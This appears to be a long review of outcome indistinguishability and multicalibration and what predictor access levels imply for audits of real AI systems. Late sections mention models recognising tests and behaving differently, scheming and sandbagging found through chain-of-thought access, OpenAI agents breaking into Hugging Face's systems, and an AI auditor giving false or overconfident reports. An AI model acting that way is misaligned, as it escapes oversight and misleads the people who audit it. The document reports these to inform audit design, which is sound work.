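With sample access, the test can also use the prediction. Suppose predictions are rounded to m levels and there is a test for each subgroup S and level u, which accepts when the case is in S, the outcome is yes and the prediction rounds to u. The test's advantage is the share of the population that is in S and has a prediction rounding to u, times the calibration error among those cases. Hu and colleagues express the same thing with weights, keeping a function's value on cases whose prediction falls in a certain interval and setting it to 0 elsewhere.

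This also explains why multicalibration required such a small advantage, α²γ/m, in the first section. The smallest slice that counts contains a fraction α/m of its subgroup, and the subgroup contains at least a fraction γ of the population. A calibration error of α on so few cases gives a test an advantage of only α × (α/m) × γ.

Going from multicalibration to indistinguishability requires much less overhead. Each test gives one subgroup for every combination of outcome and rounded prediction, 2m in all, and calibration to within ε/4 on these subgroups keeps the test's advantage below ε. Half of ε covers the slices large enough to count, and the other half covers the rest.

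The recipe doesn't work when the checker can query the predictor. The sets S₁ and S₀ then depend on the whole predictor, so changing the prediction for one patient can move other patients in or out of them, and no fixed list of subgroups can represent the test.

### Tests that read several files

The theorem in the first section implies that reading m files instead of one multiplies the largest possible advantage by at most m. How fast the advantage grows within this limit depends on the kind of error.

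Suppose the program gives every patient a 50% chance of survival and 55% survive. A test that reads one file has an advantage of 0.05. A test that reads 100 files and accepts if at least 53 of the patients survived has an advantage of about 0.38, and one that reads 400 files with a suitable cutoff has an advantage of about 0.68. While the advantage is small, it grows roughly with the square root of the number of files, because chance variation hides much of the difference.

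Overconfident predictions fare worse. Suppose the program assigns zero probability to a complication that occurs in 1% of patients. A test that accepts when it sees at least one complication has an advantage of 0.01 with one file, 0.096 with ten and 0.63 with a hundred. The increase at ten files is almost the tenfold maximum the theorem allows, so its bound cannot be much improved in general.

The proof turns a test on m files into a test on one file by filling in the other m − 1 records. Some are real records from a stock of past files. The rest have outcomes drawn from the predictor, which requires query access. At the lower levels, which lack that access, a circuit can have the records built in, so the argument still works for the class of all circuits of a given size. It doesn't work for a short list of named subgroups, because the list contains no tests with such records built in. A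 certificate for the list alone therefore gives no general bound for a person who compares fifty files at once.

Comparing files also allows tests that have no natural single-file form. Dwork and colleagues describe one that estimates the rate of yes outcomes in two groups and rejects with probability equal to the difference between the rates. If the real rates differ by ten percentage points and the drawn outcomes show no difference, with large samples the test accepts about 90% of the time on real outcomes and almost always on drawn ones. The predictor fails because it understates the difference between the groups.

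In *Supersimulators*, Dwork and Tankala (2025) study the related problem of how well tests with limited computing power can use many independent samples to tell two distributions apart. An earlier answer relied on multicalibration. They show that calibrated multiaccuracy, meaning multiaccuracy plus calibration over the whole population, is enough.

### How large a predictor is enough

Dwork and colleagues measure the size of a test or predictor by the number of gates (elementary logic operations) in a circuit that computes it. In the table, s is the maximum size of a test, q is the maximum number of queries it makes, and d is the number of yes/no features in a case. O(·) leaves out constant factors.

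| Access level | What the test has besides the case and outcome | Size of predictor that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| No access | nothing | O(s/ε²) |
| Sample access | the prediction p(x) | O(s/ε²) |
| Query access | answers to q queries | s · q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code access | a description of p | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

The last row allows tests whose size is any fixed power of d plus the length of the description. None of these bounds depends on how complicated the true probabilities p\* are. They all come from the audit-and-update loop, which stops after at most about 1/ε² rounds, so the differences between them come from how much each round adds to the predictor.

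Each round adds a multiple of the test's weight, A(x,1) − A(x,0), to the predictions. The new circuit contains the old one, two copies of the test (one for each outcome) and some gates for the arithmetic. Dwork and colleagues assume that the arithmetic takes at most s gates, so with no access a round adds at most 3s gates. At the very lax tolerance of ε = 0.25, a loop that starts with every prediction at 1/2 makes at most four updates and adds at most 12s gates. At ε = 0.1, it makes at most 25 and adds at most 75s gates.

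With sample access, both copies of the test take the current prediction for the same case x as an input. The old circuit already computes this prediction, so it is enough to wire its output to each copy.

The growth is also mild when outcomes can take more than two values. For outcomes with L possible values, *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) gives a multicalibrated predictor that calls functions from the class only O((log L)/ε²) times, but the number of different predictions it can output may grow like (1/ε)^(L−1).

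A test with query access needs predictions for other cases. The finished predictor has to be an ordinary circuit that works without outside help, so wherever the test makes a query, the construction inserts a complete copy of the current predictor. The two copies of the test need 2q copies of the predictor between them, and one more supplies the old prediction for x. If the current predictor has size S, the next one has size at most

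3s + (2q + 1)S.

With ten queries, each round multiplies the predictor's size by at least 21. If we count the initial constant predictor as size zero, the bound is 3s after one round, 66s after two, 1,389s after three and 29,172s after four. After the 25 rounds that ε = 0.1 may require, it is more than 10^32 times s. For a fixed ε, the size is polynomial in s and q, but the exponent grows quickly as ε shrinks.

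Building a predictor out of tests that query it is not circular, because in each round the test queries only the current version, which is a fixed circuit. Once the answers are fixed, the test is an ordinary function of the case and the outcome, and the weight identity from the first section holds. Each update brings the predictions closer to p\*, which doesn't change between rounds, so the loop stops as early as it does without queries.

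When the checker can read the predictor's code, its tests can grow with the predictor. Describing a circuit of size S takes roughly S log S bits, and the size of the next test may be some fixed power of that length. The predictor that incorporates this test is at least as large as the test, so each round can raise the predictor's size to a power instead of multiplying it. If every round squared the size, a circuit with 1,000 gates would reach 10^48 gates after four rounds.

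Most of this growth comes from the permitted size of the tests, since access to the code adds little by itself. Dwork and colleagues also consider tests whose size grows more slowly than the length of the predictor's description. When test size grows roughly with the square root of that length, a predictor of size O(s/ε⁴) suffices. If the tests only run the code q times, the bound is close to the one for query access, with extra factors for encoding and decoding the circuit. A test that reads the whole code has to be larger than the predictor, so this construction already yields predictors that fool tests larger than themselves, as *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) points out.

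### Why some predictors must be large

Dwork and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no construction can avoid rapid growth for every p\*, even if it avoids all those copies. In their proof, simple tests force the predictor to compute a series of increasingly hard functions.

For example, suppose each case has a random label j from 1 to 20 and twenty features set by fair coin flips. The outcome is yes if an odd number of the first j features equal 1. Each test reads the label and only one feature. The test for label 7 reads feature 7 and queries the predictor on the same features with label 6. The right answer for label 7 is the right answer for label 6, reversed if feature 7 equals 1, so the test can check the outcome with one query and one feature.

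If a predictor is right for label 1 and outputs 1/2 for every other label, no test that reads one feature has any advantage without queries, even if it sees the predictions. With queries, the test for label 2 can get the right answer for label 1 from the predictor and use it to work out the outcome. It accepts every real record with label 2 but only half of the drawn ones. Records with label 2 are a twentieth of the total, so the test's advantage is 1/40. If someone corrects the predictor for label 2, the test for label 3 gains an advantage, and so on up to label 20. To pass every test, the predictor must take account of all twenty features, although each test reads only one.

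A circuit needs only a few dozen gates to compute this outcome, so the example doesn't force the predictor to be large. Forcing a large predictor requires functions that become much harder to compute along the chain, while each stays easy to check with the help of the one before. Dwork and colleagues use clique counting. A graph is a set of points, some pairs of which are linked, and a k-clique is a set of k points that are all linked to each other. Each case is a graph with n points and a label j, and the outcome depends on the number of j-cliques.

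We can count j-cliques using a program that counts (j − 1)-cliques. For each of the graph's n points, we query the program on the smaller graph made up of that point's neighbours and the links among them. Each (j − 1)-clique in this smaller graph forms a j-clique together with the point. The sum of the n answers counts each j-clique j times, so we divide it by j. For example, if four points are all linked, each has three neighbours with three links among them. The answers add up to 12, and dividing by 3 gives 4 triangles.

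The outcome must be yes or no, but a clique count is a number. Each case therefore also includes a random selection of positions in the count's binary form, and the outcome is yes if an odd number of the digits at those positions are 1. Two queries that differ only in whether one position is selected reveal the digit at that position, so a test can recover the whole count.

The harder complication is that a certificate only forces the predictor to be right on most cases. The predictor could be wrong on exactly the small graphs that a test needs to query, and errors might build up along the chain. A method that Oded Goldreich and Guy Rothblum published in 2018 solves this. It turns a question about any particular graph into questions about randomly generated graphs, and it gives the right count with probability at least 2/3 as long as the answers are wrong on clearly less than a quarter of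 such graphs. The test can make its own errors rare by repeating this and taking the majority answer.

The proof then goes up the chain one label at a time. The test for the first label computes the outcome by itself, so the predictor, rounded to 0 or 1, must be right on at least 98% of the cases with that label. If the predictor is right on at least 94% of the cases with one label, the test for the next label computes the outcome correctly at least 99% of the time, and the certificate then forces the predictor to be right on at least 94% of that label's cases too. This requires ε = 1/(100k) for a chain of k labels, because each test can gain an advantage only on its own 1/k of the cases. At the end of the chain, the predictor is right on most graphs labelled k, and together with Goldreich and Rothblum's method it can count the k-cliques in any graph. It therefore cannot be much faster than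 the best algorithm for counting k-cliques.

The theorem assumes that, for some constant α above zero, no randomized algorithm counts k-cliques in fewer than about n^(αk) steps. A much faster algorithm would refute the counting version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture. Under this assumption, there is an efficiently samplable distribution of cases, each about n² bits long, and a set of k tests that run in about n³ steps with about n queries. No predictor that runs in far fewer than n^(αk) steps passes all k tests at ε = 1/(100k). If clique counting also requires circuits of size about n^(αk), the same bound applies to the predictor's size.

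If the fastest known algorithms are the best possible, counting the nine-point cliques in a graph with n points takes about n^7.1 steps. For n = 1,000, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, each test takes about 10^9 steps, and any predictor that passes at ε = 1/900 takes about 10^21. If tests of the same size had only sample access, a predictor with about 10^15 gates would be enough. Dwork and colleagues use this gap to argue that auditors should have query access.

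For query tests of polynomial size, the construction gives a predictor of size d^O(1/ε²), while the lower bound rules out anything much smaller than d^Ω(1/ε) (O and Ω both omit constant factors). A smaller predictor might therefore be possible, but its size must still depend exponentially on 1/ε.

In cryptography, an imitation usually needs to be only moderately more complex than the tests it must pass, however complex the original is. The predictors for no access and sample access fit this pattern. The pattern fails with query access if the known clique-counting algorithms are the best possible, because passing these simple tests is then about as hard as computing the outcomes themselves.

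Dwork and colleagues designed these outcomes to be hard, though, with an exact rule connecting each case to easier ones. The theorem gives no reason to expect such a rule in medical records or loan data. It does show that some outcomes have no small predictor that passes every simple query test, so we can't guarantee in general that one exists.

Their second lower bound rests on a milder assumption, BPP ≠ PSPACE. This says that some problems solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the input size have no polynomial-time randomized algorithm. The proof uses a chain that gets longer as the cases get larger and ends in one of the hardest problems in PSPACE. No polynomial-time predictor passes the tests, although every test runs in polynomial time. The clique result doesn't rule out all polynomial-time predictors, because for any fixed k a polynomial-time algorithm can count k-cliques.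 But the outcomes in the second result may take exponential time to generate, and ε must shrink as the cases get larger, whereas in the clique result it stays the same for a given k.

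## What do these access levels imply for audits of real AI systems?

Auditors of real AI systems usually distinguish between black-box, grey-box and white-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines these terms by what an investigator can obtain. Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside, which is usually all a regulator or incident team has when it arrives after the fact. Grey-box access covers a deployed system's records, such as logs, prompts and traces of the tools it used. White-box access includes the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the training data and the code used to produce the model. The table matches each common arrangement with the nearest formal level.

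| What the auditor receives | Nearest formal level | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases with predictions and outcomes | Sample access | The developer may have chosen the cases |
| An API, through which outside programs send requests to the model | Query access | Limits on requests, filters around the model, no outcomes |
| Some of the model's internal activations | Between query and code access | The original four levels have no place for it |
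| Weights and code | Code access | The auditor may be unable to make sense of them |

### Where the correspondence is loose

A certificate holds for one distribution of cases, and whoever selects the records determines that distribution. Suppose a predictor overstates risk by 20 percentage points at one hospital, which supplies a tenth of the patients. A test that singles out that hospital's patients has an advantage of 0.02 on the full records, but none if the developer leaves the hospital out. Selection can also happen without intent to mislead. For example, a lender learns whether people repay only if it lent to them.

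An audit through an API can require many requests. If the predictions are near one half, an auditor needs about 400 cases to tell an advantage of 0.05 from chance. At 50 queries per case, the test needs 20,000 requests, which takes 20 days at 1,000 requests a day. The API may also return output from a larger system whose filters block some answers. OpenAI has therefore given some outside testers versions of its models with fewer safeguards.

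An API also provides no outcomes, although all four formal levels assume them. An auditor with an API but no record of outcomes cannot calculate any test's advantage. She can only compare the predictions with one another or with what she already knows.

Activations are the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. An auditor who sees some of them can run tests that neither past predictions nor queries allow, but she can't simulate the whole model as someone with the code can.

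### The argument for query access

Dwork and colleagues use their lower bound to argue that if courts use programs to predict risk, auditors should at least be able to query those programs. They reason that, with the same computing power, an auditor who can make queries may be able to run much stronger tests than one who sees only past predictions.

The clique-counting theorem partly supports this, but it only bounds the size of a passing predictor in the worst case. It doesn't estimate how many more faults an auditor would find by querying a particular program. A hospital's predictor might already fail a test on past records, or it might have errors that no simple test can detect at any access level.

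The tests in the proof also use queries in an unusual way, working out the outcome of a harder case from the predictor's answers on easier ones. An auditor is more likely to change one feature and see how the prediction changes, or to make up a thousand patients of a rare kind. These queries help her find a suspicious pattern. Once she has written the pattern down, for example as "the program gives unconscious patients too low a risk", anyone can test it on past records without another query, as in the lunchtime attack. In practice, queries may help mostly with finding a good test, and the theorem doesn't address that search.

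Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, measured how well such a search can work. They trained eight models on records from the International Stroke Trial and made 24 flawed copies. Each copy either understated the risk of a subgroup, reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or had an implausible step in risk at some value of a feature such as age. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, audited every model three times with a tool that returned only predictions, and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. One flaw affected only 1% of patients, but GPT-6 Astra found it every time. The flaw was large, and an auditor that can query the model can make up as many such patients as it likes.

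The task was easier than a real audit, because the flaws were large and the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the task found all 24 flaws. GPT-6 Astra also reported problems in 21 of its 24 audits of the clean models. Of the reports that a program could check, 60% failed a check the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of these described real but small effects, though 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. No auditor in the study had to work from past predictions alone, so we can't tell from the results how much the queries added.

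Queries can also expose faults that a test for outcome indistinguishability cannot detect, because the test treats recorded outcomes as correct. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), Liu and Yang simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and trained a small network on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, as can happen when families take dying patients home. The network learned only about half of the resulting drop in recorded risk. Its predictions for these women were too low, but would probably look too high when compared with the records. With a tool for calculations, GPT-6 Astra found the subgroup in all six runs by checking whether the network's predictions for these women fitted their other characteristics.

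The kind of access also affects how much work an audit takes. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) studies auditors who check a model's performance with its owner's help. To detect a discrepancy of size g, an auditor who can only draw fresh cases from a real population needs on the order of 1/g² cases. If a program generates the cases and the auditor can set the program's random choices, about 1/g calls are enough. For g = 0.01, ignoring constant factors, that means 10,000 cases or 100 calls.

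### Why code access can amount to less in practice

At the code level, the theory allows tests whose running time is polynomial in the length of the code, which is more time than any person has. Reading a billion weights at one per second would take almost 32 years, and the reader would still not know what the model does. Cryptographic results also imply that some programs can have properties that no reader with bounded computing power can detect, even with the complete code.

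An auditor with the code can still run it, but running it tells her little more than queries do. The second of the two studies by Liu and Yang tested this. They hid a relationship in each of a set of networks, for example a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high, and asked GPT-6 Astra to explain what the network computes. When it had to read the weights without tools, it recovered the relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights, but in only 4 of 6 runs on networks with 3,457. With a tool for running calculations, it succeeded in all 27 runs in which the tool held the weights and in all 12 in which the tool returned only predictions. The largest networks in both groups had 38,401 weights. GPT-6 Astra raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without a hidden relationship.

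These networks had at most 20 inputs and computed fairly smooth functions, so a program could map them almost completely by sampling. A language model accepts any text, and a harmful behaviour may appear only after one particular request, which queries can easily miss. We can therefore infer little from the result for small networks about whether access to the weights would help audit a large language model.

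Human auditors can run out of time even when they get unusually wide access. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated on OpenAI's premises. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days and too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that these agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. In the theory's terms, the investigators could run only a small part of the tests that their access to the records allowed.

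### The debate over white-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for wider access. It argues that auditors need a model's weights, activations and gradients, which show how small changes inside the model affect its output. With these, auditors can search for harmful inputs more efficiently, study the model's internal workings and retrain it to see what it can do.

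*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and examines when an auditor needs more. Queries test the actual system, work for any kind of model and carry less risk than handing over the model's internals. According to the paper, query results are also guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice.

That last claim is doubtful for models that can recognise a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. In the formal framework, this is a change of distribution. A predictor gives one answer to each case, but if audit cases contain signs of being a test, its answers to them may not resemble its answers in use. Queries help only if the auditor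 can write cases without such signs.

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) raises the more practical objection that Casper and colleagues outlined many directions for white-box audits but no concrete technique, and it supplies one. A steering vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept, such as a person's gender. An auditor can shift the activations along it to see whether the model's decisions change. This method often indicated substantial bias where the paper's black-box test indicated little. A different black-box test then confirmed the risk, so queries could have exposed the bias, although the ones the auditors first chose did not.

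Auditors can benefit from access to a model even without its weights. OpenAI let several outside organisations read its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. OpenAI says this helped them identify cases of scheming and of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could, and that some of these might have been impossible to recognise any other way. This is the developer's own report, and OpenAI doesn't say how many cases the testers would have missed without this access. Still, the report makes a plausible case for a kind of access that none of the four formal levels describes.

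### What auditors may see now

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most outside evaluations still rely on black-box access. European Union law now allows much more access. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and appoint independent experts to do so. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can use this power when a company has supplied insufficient information or when a scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. Companies that refuse access face fines.

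The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request access to a company's AI system, including APIs, source code, weights and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs, up to every level of access the company's own employees have. Two provisions deal with weaknesses of an ordinary API. The company may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to switch off logging that would track what the evaluators do. But the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission has to request it case by case.

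In the United States, wider access depends on voluntary pledges. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring in "embedded evaluators" with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first evaluator will be Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work and already has a joint business group with Accenture. It concedes that standards for access, reporting and funding are unsettled.

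OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The evaluators are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, and Goodfire studies the internals of models. The access OpenAI describes goes well beyond queries. In a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it says that evaluators receive model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data and records from monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

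The scope is much narrower than an employee's access, though. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. METR's first assessment covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding its successes. METR's findings will be evidence about that run. METR may set its own priorities within the run, but the choice of run limits the evidence it sees, as a developer's choice of logs would.

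Evaluators' access to staff is also limited. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to its employees. She says such conversations help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

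Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes terms under which OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

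## Should the tests be subgroups that people name or all subgroups that can be computed?

A hospital can check its risk predictor for errors in subgroups that people name, such as women, patients over 65 and patients who need an interpreter. Or it can choose a set of recorded features and a limit on complexity, and test every subgroup that a rule within that limit can pick out from those features, including subgroups nobody has thought of.

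People can read a list of named subgroups and argue with it. For example, a patients' association can object that it leaves out people with disabilities. Each subgroup is also there for a reason, perhaps because the law forbids discrimination against it or because earlier programs failed it, so everyone knows why a failed test matters. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) uses subgroups of this kind, based on attributes such as race, gender and age that practitioners may consider sensitive.

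But a program can treat every group on a list well and still treat some people very badly. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. In their example, half of the population is black and half white, half of each are women, and a classifier accepts only black men and white women. It accepts 50% of each race and 50% of each gender, but no black women. This is the XOR pattern from the first section, with race and gender as the two features. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard training methods to real data.

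Adding black women to the list would fix this case, but whoever writes the list also has to foresee the next one, which may involve age and employment. One remedy is to name attributes and let a rule generate the combinations. Kearns and colleagues cite Facebook's hate-speech policy, as ProPublica described it in 2017, which protected any group defined by a combination of protected attributes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues go further and allow any class of subgroups that a procedure of bounded complexity can identify.

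The subgroups that can be computed don't always include all the ones that people name. If nothing in a hospital's records indicates which patients need an interpreter, no rule can compute that group from the records, but the hospital could still ask its patients and test the group separately.

### What a larger class costs

Suppose each patient has 20 yes/no attributes. Fixing the value of one attribute defines 40 subgroups, and fixing the values of four defines 77,520, because there are 4,845 ways to choose the four attributes and 16 ways to set their values.

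The auditor wants to estimate the advantage of each subgroup's test to within 0.01, with 95% confidence that all the estimates are that accurate. For N subgroups, 20,000 × ln(40N) records are enough, by Hoeffding's inequality applied to all the tests at once.

| Subgroups of patients with 20 yes/no attributes | Number N | ln N | Records that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix one attribute | 40 | 3.7 | 148,000 |
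| Fix exactly four attributes | 77,520 | 11.3 | 299,000 |
| Fix any number of attributes | 3.5 billion | 22 | 513,000 |
| Any circuit of up to 100 gates | under 2^1,780 | under 1,234 | 25 million |
| Every possible subgroup | 2^1,048,576 | 726,817 | 14.5 billion |

Going from one attribute to four roughly triples the logarithm but only doubles the number of records, because some of the records are needed for the 95% confidence, and that number is the same for both classes. Exhaustive search, however, has to compute about 1,900 times as many averages. At a hundredth of a second each, the 40 averages take less than a second and the 77,520 about 13 minutes, while the 3.5 billion in the third row would take over a year. There are too many circuits to check one by one, so the auditor has to use a learning algorithm, with the weaker guarantees described earlier.

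In the last row, the certificate covers every possible error, and the bound requires about 14,000 records for each of the roughly one million possible patients. Restricting the tests to small circuits cuts the number of records required by a factor of nearly 600.

### When the class is infinite

Counting subgroups no longer works once a feature such as age can take any value, since "older than t" then describes infinitely many of them. A class can instead be measured by its VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of patients from which its subgroups can pick out every possible subset. The VC dimension of the "older than t" subgroups is one, because given two patients of different ages, a subgroup can contain both, neither or only the older one, but never only the younger one. It is two for age ranges and d + 1 for halfspaces in d features.

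For tests whose weights can take any value between −1 and 1, Hu and colleagues use a version called the fat-shattering dimension. It counts a case as sorted only if the weight can go clearly above or clearly below some reference value. Dwork and her co-authors had shown that about log N/ε⁴ records are enough to learn an indistinguishable predictor. Hu and colleagues replace log N with the fat-shattering dimension and prove that, apart from powers of 1/ε, no learner can succeed with fewer records.

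They also found that a shorter list of tests can require more data. This happens when the learner has to do nearly as well as the best predictor in a given set, where a predictor's error is the largest advantage any test has against it. Removing tests can greatly lower the best predictor's error, which gives the learner a harder standard to meet.

Restricting the tests also reduces the data needed to check a distribution. In *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) ask whether the patients with a disease look like a uniform draw from all combinations of yes/no features, or whether a small decision tree picks out a subgroup that is overrepresented among them. With 100 features, detecting every possible difference takes on the order of 2^50 patients (about 10^15). Detecting only the differences that a class of VC dimension d can express takes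 on the order of d/ε² patients. For circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of features, the number of patients is also polynomial. The same argument applies to a certificate if each sample is a case with its outcome, because the auditor then only has to estimate how often each test accepts.

The VC bound allows for the worst distribution of cases. Bun and colleagues give a sharper bound based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can match random +1 and −1 labels on cases from the reference distribution. Apart from constant factors, the number of cases needed lies between their bound and its square root, so if their bound is a million patients, as few as a thousand might be enough.

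Multicalibration requires more records, and how many depends less on the number of subgroups than on what they can express together. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures error by adding up the calibration errors at all prediction values within a subgroup. For a fixed list of k subgroups, a learner can divide the population into at most 2^k cells, according to which subgroups each case belongs to, and predict the average outcome in each cell. This takes on the order of 2^k/ε² records. If the number of subgroups may grow as ε shrinks, even slowly, the requirement becomes 1/ε³, up to logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, the cell method needs 640,000 records for six subgroups and 1.28 million for seven, compared with a million under the 1/ε³ rate. The guarantee for the original algorithm by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, converted to the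 same measure, required 1/ε⁷.

The proof that 1/ε³ is necessary uses a simple population. Each case has one ordered feature, and the probability of a yes rises in steps as that feature increases. The subgroups are few, but combinations of them approximate every group of the form "all cases below this point", so a predictor that is calibrated in every subgroup has to get the steps nearly right. A few broad demographic groups rarely have this effect, because a predictor can be calibrated within them while giving very coarse predictions.

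All of these figures assume that the auditor knows the outcomes. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows that she sometimes doesn't need all of them. Suppose a hospital has a sample of confirmed patients and a sample of the general population whose disease status is unknown, and it knows that 10% of people have the disease. If 30% of confirmed patients are women over 65, then 3% of the population are women over 65 with the disease. If such women make up 20% of the population and their average prediction is 12%, the predictions account for only 2.4%. The difference of 0.006 is the test's advantage, and the predictions for these women are on average three percentage points too low. The number of records needed again grows only with the logarithm of the number of subgroups. But the method assumes that the confirmed patients are typical of everyone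 with the disease, so it would understate the problem in a subgroup that doctors tend to underdiagnose.

### Does the choice matter in practice?

For named subgroups, ordinary training may already calibrate a model well enough. In the first large comparison, Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine data sets with 10 to 20 subgroups each. On tabular data, such as census and credit records, applying the algorithms to a simple neural network after training did not reduce the calibration error in its worst-calibrated subgroup. The algorithms could help models that were already poorly calibrated, as well as larger image and language models, though the largest of those image and language models had only 90 million parameters. The algorithms were also sensitive to their settings and prone to overfitting.

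This fits the argument about squared error in the section on auditing. A network can easily represent a subgroup defined by one or two attributes, so if its predictions are too low there, training can reduce the loss by raising them. The argument is weaker for subgroups that are hard for the network to represent, which Hansen and colleagues deliberately left out.

Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of subgroup in *MCGrad*. Their method, which Meta uses in hundreds of models, takes a set of features instead of a list of subgroups. It fits small decision trees to the errors of an existing predictor, adds the trees' output to the predictor's, and repeats this with the new prediction as an extra feature. It stops when another round would no longer improve predictions on held-out data. By default, each tree has at most five leaves, so each leaf is a subgroup defined by at most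 four conditions.

Tax and colleagues started from logistic regression on 11 public data sets. They measured the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any subgroup, once over a list of fewer than 15 subgroups and once over a large set of automatically generated combinations. The table gives the average percentage reduction.

| Method | Receives the list? | Listed subgroups | Generated subgroups |
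|---|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | no | 54 | 56.1 |
| One round of two-level trees | yes | 51 | 11.9 |
| Original multicalibration algorithm | yes | 36 | 1.4 |
| Isotonic regression (ordinary calibration) | no | 16 | 9.6 |

The two methods that received the list did much better on the listed subgroups than on others, so their protection did not extend far beyond the list. MCGrad did about as well on the listed subgroups as the better of the two, without having seen the list. A long list also slows down predictions. With 1,000 subgroups, MCGrad took about 20 microseconds per prediction, while the other two multicalibration methods took about 1,300 and 5,000.

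Tax and colleagues say that their results contradict Hansen and colleagues' observations that isotonic regression is often competitive with multicalibration algorithms and that multicalibration may reduce accuracy. The two studies disagree less than this suggests, since both found the original algorithm unreliable. Because the public experiments began with logistic regression, they don't show whether a well-trained neural network would need the correction.

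In live tests at Meta, 24 of 27 models did significantly better with MCGrad than with their previous standard calibration method. In a separate evaluation of 120 models, overall calibration improved for 86%. These figures come from Meta's own staff and measure performance on the whole population, so they are evidence that the method is useful but not that it protects unlisted subgroups. According to Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, the known theoretical guarantees for MCGrad hold on average over the tests, whereas a certificate must hold for every test. If the average advantage over a hundred tests is 0.001, one test can still have an advantage of 0.1.

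Tax and colleagues also report that many engineers at Meta struggled to define the relevant groups and had no guidelines. This weakens the case for lists, since people can only debate a list if somebody can write a sensible one. But people still have to choose the features that MCGrad protects, and a poor choice is harder to notice than a group missing from a list.

### Subgroups learned from outcomes

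An audit can also find a few subgroups in the data and then test only those. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) to predict the outcome. Two patients count as similar if many of the trees sort them into the same leaf, and the audit divides the patients into "pockets" of similar patients. A second set of pockets, based on a linear model, catches errors that follow one strong predictor. The auditor then tests the pockets on separate data and reports any pocket with too few patients as untested.

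The audit first looks for pockets of records where the predictor is wrong, then checks whether it is more wrong for one named group than for another within the same pocket. Modenesi and colleagues applied it to synthetic data from a well-known study of a program that selected patients for extra care. The program's score was based on costs, and Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients. Modenesi and colleagues converted the score into a prediction of illness and found no detectable error overall, but the prediction was too low for the sickest third of the records and too high for the rest. Black patients were overrepresented in the sickest third. Predictions there were too low for both Black and white patients, and a gap between the two groups remained within the pockets. Correcting the score for the sickest patients would therefore help many Black patients but would not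 by itself close the gap.

They also audited APACHE IVa, a score that intensive care units use to predict deaths. In a low-risk subgroup that made up half of the stays with a prediction, predicted mortality was more than twice the observed rate.

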